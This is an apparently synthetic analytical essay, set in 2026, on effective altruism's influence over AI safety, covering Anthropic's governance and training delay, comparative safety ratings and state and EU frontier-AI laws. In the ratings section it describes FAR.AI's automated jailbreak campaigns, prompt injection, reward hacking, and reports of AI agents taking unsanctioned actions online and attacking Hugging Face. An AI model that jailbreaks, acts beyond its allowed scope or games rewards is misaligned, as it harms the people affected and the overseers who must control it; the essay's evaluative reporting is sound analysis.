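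Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from teams that improve models to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. The staff transfers may be the best sign of seriousness in the announcement, because good engineers are scarce and a company that only wanted publicity would have kept them on its products.

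Tech Trenches is unconvinced, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share filing that it had put off a training run by more than a month. The filing described the delay as a business risk, and the company presented it as an example of leadership only after the listing. Meanwhile, it kept selling new models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more in November. The share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds were also due to buy the stock that day.

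The filing is evidence for both sides, as Tech Trenches concedes. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, so Anthropic almost certainly delayed something. It also made the decision before it could benefit from the essay's publicity. This was better than its position in June, when it offered to slow down only if every rival did too.

Even if the six-week delay had stopped all work, it would have set Anthropic back by about two and a half months of progress at its old speed, based on the pace METR measured. That is only about a quarter of the eleven months the company had gained on its earlier trend in a year. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

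### The trust and the shareholders

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That day, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's models were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. Investors can now respond to a delay by selling their shares, which would make its financial cost visible.

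Anthropic has more protection against commercial pressure than most companies. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good along with profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company warned investors in its filing that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them.

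The trust is also one of the clearest signs of EA influence on how a frontier company is run. Besides Christiano, its first members included Zachary Robinson, who then headed the American body that housed several EA organisations. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, used to be a manager at GiveWell. OpenAI's non-profit board once had similar power and links to EA, but Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable body.

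NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly and would have to work through the directors it appoints. The trust is meant to check the founders, but its control of the board also lets Anthropic use an exemption from a stock exchange rule that would otherwise require an independent committee to nominate directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is a founder, the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

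The more serious weakness is that the founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards that majority, their approval alone would be enough. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described to NPR a scenario in which the trust's directors want to hold a model back for a few months of extra tests, and the founders and employees, who would lose money, join forces to remove the trust's power.

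The unanimity requirement makes abolishing the trustees less likely, since any one of seven people who have stayed together for five years could block it. But the threat alone might discourage trustees from fights. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 and still had to take him back within days.

Everyone at Anthropic now has more money at stake. Each co-founder's shares are worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though early staff must own far more than recent hires. The co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, which weakens the motive of personal greed. But an effective altruist who plans to give away billions has an altruistic reason to want a high share price, and it is easier to act on that reason than on greed with a clear conscience.

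### Former allies

The listing also led some of Anthropic's former supporters to break with it openly. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the first day of trading to demand a ban on AI systems that build stronger AI by themselves. Adler, who had relayed other researchers' harsh view of the company, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Three former employees and two people familiar with the company said that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew.

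Part of the disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. thezvi wrote in October that Anthropic looks good, and its lapses fixable, to anyone who thinks competence and care can make AI safe. To those who think the problem goes far deeper, being the best of the companies isn't enough. They can want Anthropic stopped even if it hasn't lied, and a costly act such as the refusal in February won't change their minds.

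The signatories of the "MisAnthropic" statement do accuse Anthropic of dishonesty. The accusation would carry more weight if they agreed on what the company should have done, but Mint notes that they include both supporters of faster AI and people who want to slow it down. One signatory is Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. A month before the statement, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was in early talks for Hugging Face to become one of its evaluators.

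## Outside ratings of AI companies' safety

Several organisations have graded the AI companies side by side on the same criteria, which makes it harder to pick only the episodes that suit one's case. If effective altruism made the companies it influenced safer, Anthropic should score highest and companies with few links to the movement should score lower. The ratings broadly fit that pattern. But they depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and some of the graders have ties to the movement.

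### How the AI Safety Index works

The most prominent rating is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its fourth and latest edition came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

- Risk assessment covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders.
- Current harms covers safety benchmarks, serious incidents, users' privacy and military use.
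- Safety frameworks covers published policies such as Anthropic's RSP.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.
- Governance and accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers what a company discloses and how it responds to proposed safety laws.

The staff also sent each company a survey of 35 questions on matters companies rarely make public, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Seven experts in machine learning and AI policy then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard, so every company could have earned an A. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

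The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, and OpenAI's 2.28 is just below a C+.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
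| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F | No |

The nine scores average 1.27, which is a D.

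### What Anthropic's lead shows

Anthropic led five of the six domains. OpenAI narrowly led the other, risk assessment, where the top three companies all got a C+. Anthropic's largest lead was in governance, with a B to OpenAI's C and Google DeepMind's C-. Anthropic was also the only company to publish both the standing instructions it gives its model and a full description of how the model should behave.

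The lead almost disappears in existential safety, the domain that matters most to effective altruists. Anthropic and OpenAI tied at D+, and no company did better. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at either company or at Google DeepMind. They graded these three above the rest only because the companies do their own research and support outside researchers. EA money and staff contributed to both, so defenders can credit EA with some of the difference between a D+ and an F.

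Several reviewers also thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds stronger AI, and risked permanently losing control of it. David Krueger, a reviewer and machine learning researcher, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous" in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute.

xAI, which has few known EA links despite Musk's warnings about AI, fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A founder's fear of AI evidently isn't enough, and it may matter more whether the staff share it. Meta complicates this explanation, because it also has few EA links and yet rose from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks had shifted after a change of leadership. A company can improve without much help from the movement.

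One reviewer accused companies of safety-washing by presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. On this view, Anthropic's lead is real but mostly concerns smaller risks.

### Four editions

The first edition, in 2024, graded six companies. These are the overall grades of the three leaders since then.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
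|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C | D+ | D+ |
| Summer 2025 | C+ | C | C- |
| Winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Summer 2026 | C+ | C | C |

Anthropic has gone up one step in that time and its two closest rivals have gone up two each, so the gap has narrowed, as the race to the top predicts. But xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which were further down with a D in Winter 2025, all dropped in the next edition. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute had already warned that the gap between companies was widening, because a few motivated ones were adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards. The leaders had another reason to improve, since American and European legal deadlines were approaching.

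Companies' grades for existential safety have barely improved. No company scored above a D in Winter 2025, according to The Independent, and the best grade six months later was one step higher. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the reviewers found it "jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

One-step grade changes shouldn't count for much, because the Summer 2026 edition had a new reviewer and two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Both indicators are in the current harms domain, where OpenAI's grade fell from a B in Summer 2025 to a C a year later.

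Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C in Summer 2025 to a B- in Summer 2026, even though the company gave up its promise to pause in between. Reviewers praised the framework's detail, its named officer and its provision for outside review, but one of them also judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be right, but if they are, the grade mostly measures the quality of the document. That makes it a strong example for critics who suspect safety-washing, since a company can get a higher grade while promising less.

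The panel made the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have also weakened their promises to pause. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments built a lasting replacement.

### SaferAI's grades for the policies

SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, rates only companies' safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0% for a criterion the policy doesn't mention to 100% for meeting the highest standard, and firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover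 how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and decides who is responsible. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers expected low scores because they were comparing a young industry with ones that have managed danger for decades. But a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do far better by adopting practices already in use.

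Anthropic's one-point lead is too small to mean much, since the scoring involves judgement. Anthropic scored 49% on governance to OpenAI's 35%, partly because it was the only company to describe in detail a senior officer responsible for risk. OpenAI did better at identifying and analysing risks. SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

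Grading only the text of a policy can produce odd results. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, although the Future of Life Institute rates Google DeepMind well above Meta. Meta's policy described specific ways a catastrophe might happen, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's policy.

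Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could follow good practices it hasn't written down, or ignore good ones it has. It could also score well for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. They expect public ratings to push companies to improve, but warn that ratings may also encourage promises made mainly for reputation.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top for their policies. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent ratings would be, because the institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers do the grading.

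### Tests of the models

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the company grades do not certify that a particular model is safe to use. Other organisations test the models directly.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index, a rating of AI companies' safety, on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines two measurements.

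1. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.
2. The compliance rate is the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers.

The second is needed because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. The index gives refusals more weight because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

The scores come from five tests. One is adapted from Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,000 expert-written prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Another checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get around refusals. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the developers' own services. It runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines without extra safety filters, since a determined attacker could do the same.

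The index leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both sell AI products, helped develop the list of risks the index is based on. A good score is also weak evidence of EA's influence, because customers want the behaviour it measures anyway.

A tougher test came in July from FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley. Its staff collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques, combined them automatically and tried 1,500 of the resulting attacks on each of four leading models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or hacking. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or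 GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200.

| Company | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | Universal jailbreaks found by FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | 0 |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% | 249 |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | Not among the four |
| xAI | F | 16% | 448 |

FAR.AI's result is the best evidence in the table because it measures whether jailbreaks work, regardless of what the company has published. It also supports the defenders. The two companies with a history of EA money and staff had safeguards that held. The other two did not, though FAR.AI says that the attacks were already public and preventable with existing engineering. Google DeepMind was one of the two whose safeguards failed, despite its long-standing safety group. Still, four models are a small sample, and FAR.AI searched with known techniques, so a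 new one might get past the safeguards that held.

Results are more mixed when the models act as agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker from the security company Gray Swan that put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead on avoiding reward hacking. Google led on resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Open models did worst overall. One of Gray Swan's founders hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", so the idea has spread beyond Anthropic.

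The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and Artificial Analysis grade such different things that their scores can't be compared directly, but they agree that the biggest gap is in keeping control of very capable AI. The institute's reviewers gave their lowest grades to companies' plans for doing this. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safeguards against losing control were mostly descriptions of open research. Artificial Analysis noted that recent incidents had shown models pursuing their goals with harmful side effects, but the first version of its index tests only how models respond to requests. None of the three can yet say that a company has this danger under control.

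### What the graders can see

The Future of Life Institute grades companies mostly on public information and has to assume that their official reports are true. It left out how well they protect their models' weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. A careful company that discloses little will therefore get a worse grade than it deserves.

The survey makes this worse. The five companies that answered it ranked above the four that didn't. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and a company can also use the survey to describe safeguards it hasn't published. xAI answered the previous edition's survey but not this one, and its grade fell from D to F. Some of the correlation probably exists because companies that take safety seriously are more likely to fill in a long form about it.

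The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed its own breaches, or either company paused any training or promised to let in embedded evaluators. A new edition could easily raise or lower both companies' ratings.

### Who gives the grades

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first announced funding round, is also a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Some of the institute's reviewers also have ties to the network around effective altruism. Stuart Russell's research centre and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Robert Trager has a post, have both received EA-linked funding. Krueger initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI that the EA-funded Center for AI Safety published. The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders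 can't check whether those with closer ties graded Anthropic more generously.

Simple favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, one who raised Anthropic by a full letter each time would add only 0.14 to its score, so it would take three such reviewers to produce its 0.38 lead over OpenAI. In practice fewer people graded each domain, so each had more influence. But the panel was hard on Anthropic over its military work and its retreat from the promise to pause, which would be unexpected from reviewers who favoured the company.

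The choice of criteria is a more serious problem. The institute gives existential safety its own domain and notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. One indicator credits companies for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Someone worried mainly about jobs, surveillance or children's use of chatbots would have chosen different criteria, and the institute admits that its grades probably understate current harms. People who share many of EA's concerns helped define what counts as safe, so unsurprisingly the company closest to the movement scores best. This doesn't make the definition wrong, but it means the index can't persuade anyone who rejects the movement's priorities.

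Even a perfectly fair ranking would only compare companies with each other, so it can't show whether safety work improved across the industry or careful people gathered at Anthropic. FAR.AI's results show why the rest of the industry matters. Even with Anthropic in first place, someone whom Claude refuses to help with a weapon can take the same request to Grok.

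## The legislative record: laws and government AI institutes

Laws can bind even companies that ignore safety ratings. Influence on laws is also easier to trace than most kinds of influence, because bills have named sponsors and dated drafts, and lobbyists often put their demands in writing. The evidence of influence from effective altruism (EA) is clearest in California, where EA-funded groups helped write a frontier AI bill that failed, and some of the same people then helped pass a weaker one.

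### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed three co-sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill and often help draft it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which mainly campaigns on economic policy.

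The Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which received money from Open Philanthropy (Fortune, 2024). Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, puts the sum at nearly $10 million and claims that the centre drafted the bill "in all but name". Astral Codex Ten, a blog friendly to EA, also traces many of the bill's specifics to its three co-sponsors. Since both hostile and friendly sources say that advocacy groups shaped the bill, this is probably right.

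The two organisations were also linked through staff. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, helped shape the bill, according to 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy had earlier thanked him for research help in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a review of its own grants. Calvin later moved to Encode, which co-sponsored the next bill.

The early version of SB 1047 would have required a developer to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could rule out certain dangerous abilities before training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that couldn't certify this would have had to adopt a set of safeguards, and couldn't have started training while an unreasonable risk remained. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have written standards and reviewed the certificates.

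According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators abolished the new agency, removed the references to perjury, dropped the rules for firms that rent out large amounts of computing power, and sharply limited the state's power to penalise a company before any harm occurred. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced the agency with a nine-member board, kept the rules on renting computing power, and tied the heaviest penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat.

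In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own version. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was "not certain". This was lukewarm, but more than most rivals offered. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. As late as 15 August, The Nation (2024) wrote that no major AI company supported it.

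Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 later that month. His company, xAI, has few known EA links, but Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was also its safety adviser, according to Semafor. So the companies' positions on the bill don't closely match their EA links. Critics see Anthropic as a safety company that weakened a safety bill, while defenders think its conditional support helped the bill through the legislature. The amendments did weaken the bill, and it is uncertain whether it would have passed without them.

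Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He accepted that the matter was urgent but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach.

### SB 53, the version that passed

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, partly on that group's report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) described a narrower law that requires companies to disclose their measures against catastrophic risk but does not require particular measures.

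| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Write, follow and publish, with redactions |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
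| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |

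SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm, if the model took $500 million of computing power to train. The state can now seek at most $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a frontier company.

SB 53's own sponsors argued that its requirements for large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That was a good argument to put to nervous legislators, but it weakens the claim that the law made AI much safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies, though they had no legal duty to follow them. They had not been reporting serious incidents to a state office or sending it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

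SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before they release a new frontier model. The law probably changes more at companies that were doing less, such as xAI, which released Grok 4 without a safety report.

However, the law has a large gap, because a company must follow its published safety plan but may rewrite it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did nothing to prevent it. Calvin's complaint that the company has a weaker document for regulators is about this law.

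EA-linked groups played an important part in SB 53, but many other groups also backed it. Its co-sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The committee listed 48 supporters, among them Redwood Research, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The list also included the state's labour federation, the University of California and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, days before the final vote. All eight listed opponents were business associations. The Senate passed an early version 37–0, and the Assembly passed the final one 45–7.

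A coalition that broad might have got some AI law passed without EA, but it is less likely that the law would have been about catastrophic risk. Newsom set up the expert group because he had vetoed SB 1047, so SB 53 exists largely because of a bill that an EA-funded group helped to write. This is one of the better cases for a large counterfactual effect, though SB 53 is a modest law.

### New York, Illinois and Brussels

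The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act ended up similar to the California law. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of the ban and lower maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill in December.

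From January 2027, New York will also require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan. They will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, much faster than California usually requires, and answer to a new office inside the state's financial regulator. The link to EA is looser here. The sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, is a computer scientist who used to work at Palantir. The best-documented tie is that people in the AI safety community later gave money to his campaign for Congress, but donations made after a bill are weak evidence about who inspired it.

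With SB 315, Illinois joined the states writing frontier AI rules. Each new state law gives AI companies more reason to ask Congress for a single national standard, and that request has become the main threat to all the state laws.

The European Union went further than any American state. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can meet them. The code's safety chapter covers models trained with more than about 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that sign the chapter must adopt several practices that were previously optional.

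- It assesses four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
- It sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release.
- It brings in outside evaluators, with some exceptions.
- It reports serious incidents to the authorities.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act's duties still apply to it. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, which is up to $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. None of the other regimes has penalties large enough to worry a frontier company.

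The case for crediting EA for the code rests mostly on shared ideas. Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts who led the drafting, became worried about human extinction from AI in 2023 but had not been part of the movement. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose models, but so had others, and ChatGPT's release halfway through the negotiations would probably have forced lawmakers to address the question anyway.

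### People in government

Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were intended at least partly to influence how governments and companies handle AI. Recipients included the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and a new centre for security and technology at Georgetown University. In 2022 it backed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology specialists while they work in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks.

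Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon fellows were working in congressional offices and in the departments of defence, state and homeland security, where some of them dealt with AI policy. Critics of the programme thought a billionaire's foundation was paying for staff who would steer Washington towards speculative dangers. The funding is well documented, but it is harder to show that the fellows steered policy, because the offices choose which fellows to take and the politicians decide what to support. The arrangement was not unusual. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress.

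A second Politico report that month described a more direct influence, RAND's help in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, including its requirement that companies tell the government about their most powerful models. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was then a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but legislators have used its threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, SB 53 and the leading bill now before Congress.

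In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. A month earlier VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, had reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over his EA links. But METR had grown out of Christiano's research centre, and few people knew as much as he did about testing models for dangerous abilities. Many of those who did had come through EA-funded organisations. The best evidence for EA's influence in government is that the movement had already trained some of these people when officials needed them.

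Britain moved faster, setting up a taskforce with £100 million in 2023 and turning it into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) that November. The first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had written about the danger of racing towards "God-like AI" and had no known role in the movement. The early senior staff had closer ties to it. Jade Leung came from OpenAI and had helped to build the Centre for the Governance of AI. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and had written about alignment with Christiano and Dario Amodei. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, so an institute would probably have existed without them, though it might have had fewer people able to test a frontier model.

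AISI has found things that the companies' own testing missed. In test runs in July 2026, its agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month, and AISI is well placed to judge how common such behaviour is because it has no product to sell. But British law doesn't require companies to give AISI their models, so the institute depends on their voluntary cooperation, and it can't stop a release.

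In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and removed "safety" from its title and much of its mission, though the institute still tests models. A government can redirect an institute far more easily than it can repeal a law, and the people EA helped to place there have no say in the decision.

### Capture, and a narrow agenda

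Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture say that it and its allies spread fear to get rules that hurt their competitors. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer and business adviser writing for Blaze Media, points to Anthropic's lobbying for limits on chip exports to China, its suspicion of open models and its hiring of former Biden officials. One of them, Elizabeth Kelly, had run the US AI Safety Institute. He also notes that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund a centre that places journalists who cover AI in major newsrooms.

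The revolving door is a fair worry, but the legislative record fits poorly with the charge that these laws protect large companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, which they should have supported if it protected them. SB 53 leaves small developers alone, and its maximum penalty of $1 million won't keep anyone out of the market. It is more plausible that SB 53 favored Anthropic, which already did most of what the law requires and so had to spend less to comply than companies that had done less. That would make the law easy for Anthropic to support, but it wouldn't make the law bad.

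The evidence is stronger for a different kind of capture, in which the industry weakens the rules that govern it. SB 1047 lost its proposed agency, SB 53 passed without an audit requirement, and Hochul took the ban on dangerous releases out of the RAISE Act. This record supports suspicions of safety-washing more than suspicions of a cartel, because companies can now point to laws that require little more than they had already promised.

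Critics on the left argue that the EA network's focus on catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But California's legislature passed a law on companion chatbots in the same session, so work on catastrophic risk did not obviously displace work on present harms. Labour unions and children's groups also seem to have thought SB 53 worth supporting. In Utah, a Republican put both concerns into one bill, HB 286, which would have required a public safety plan and, for widely used chatbots, a child protection plan.

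More fundamentally, Open Philanthropy wrote that it couldn't tell whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower standards. It gave the example of a grant with a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise no effect, which is worth 40 units. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth only 20. The Trump administration makes a cruder version of the same argument about China, and the funder's candour suggests that the worry isn't just an excuse. The worry applies less to the laws that passed, since publishing a safety plan hardly slows a company down.

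### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Political attacks on the movement began well before 2026. Fortune reported that during the fight over SB 1047, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, answered a list of the bill's EA-linked supporters with "EA just doing EA things". In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

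By September the Trump administration was campaigning against effective altruism. A few days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the president called fears of AI a hoax, and that his adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked groups whose regulations could handicap America. Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A White House memo accused them of putting "shrimp over families", a dig at the movement's concern for animals.

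Effective altruism is easy to attack. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, and most are white, male and highly educated. Tying AI safety to such a group lets an opponent dismiss concerns about AI without discussing the evidence. The label is also applied to people outside the movement, including Amodei.

Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, replied that donors had given $1.4 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, enough to save an expected 340,000 lives. That answers the sneer about shrimp, but it is not evidence about whether the movement is right about AI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave a milder reply in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He thought people misread the movement because its ideas are strange, and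 saw the attention as a chance to explain them. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at an EA conference, said that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI safety seriously even now.

It is difficult to find a law that failed because of the backlash. The most visible loss came seven months before the Pentagon's post, when the White House told Utah's Senate leader that HB 286 was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House opposed it even though its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and former Google sales manager. The administration seems to object to state regulation of AI whoever proposes it, and EA is convenient to blame. Public worry about AI kept rising during the campaign.

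### Money on both sides

Opponents of regulation had more money than supporters, at least at the start of the election year. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 and made Bores one of its first targets. Meta put tens of millions into separate funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Safety-minded donors also gave elsewhere.

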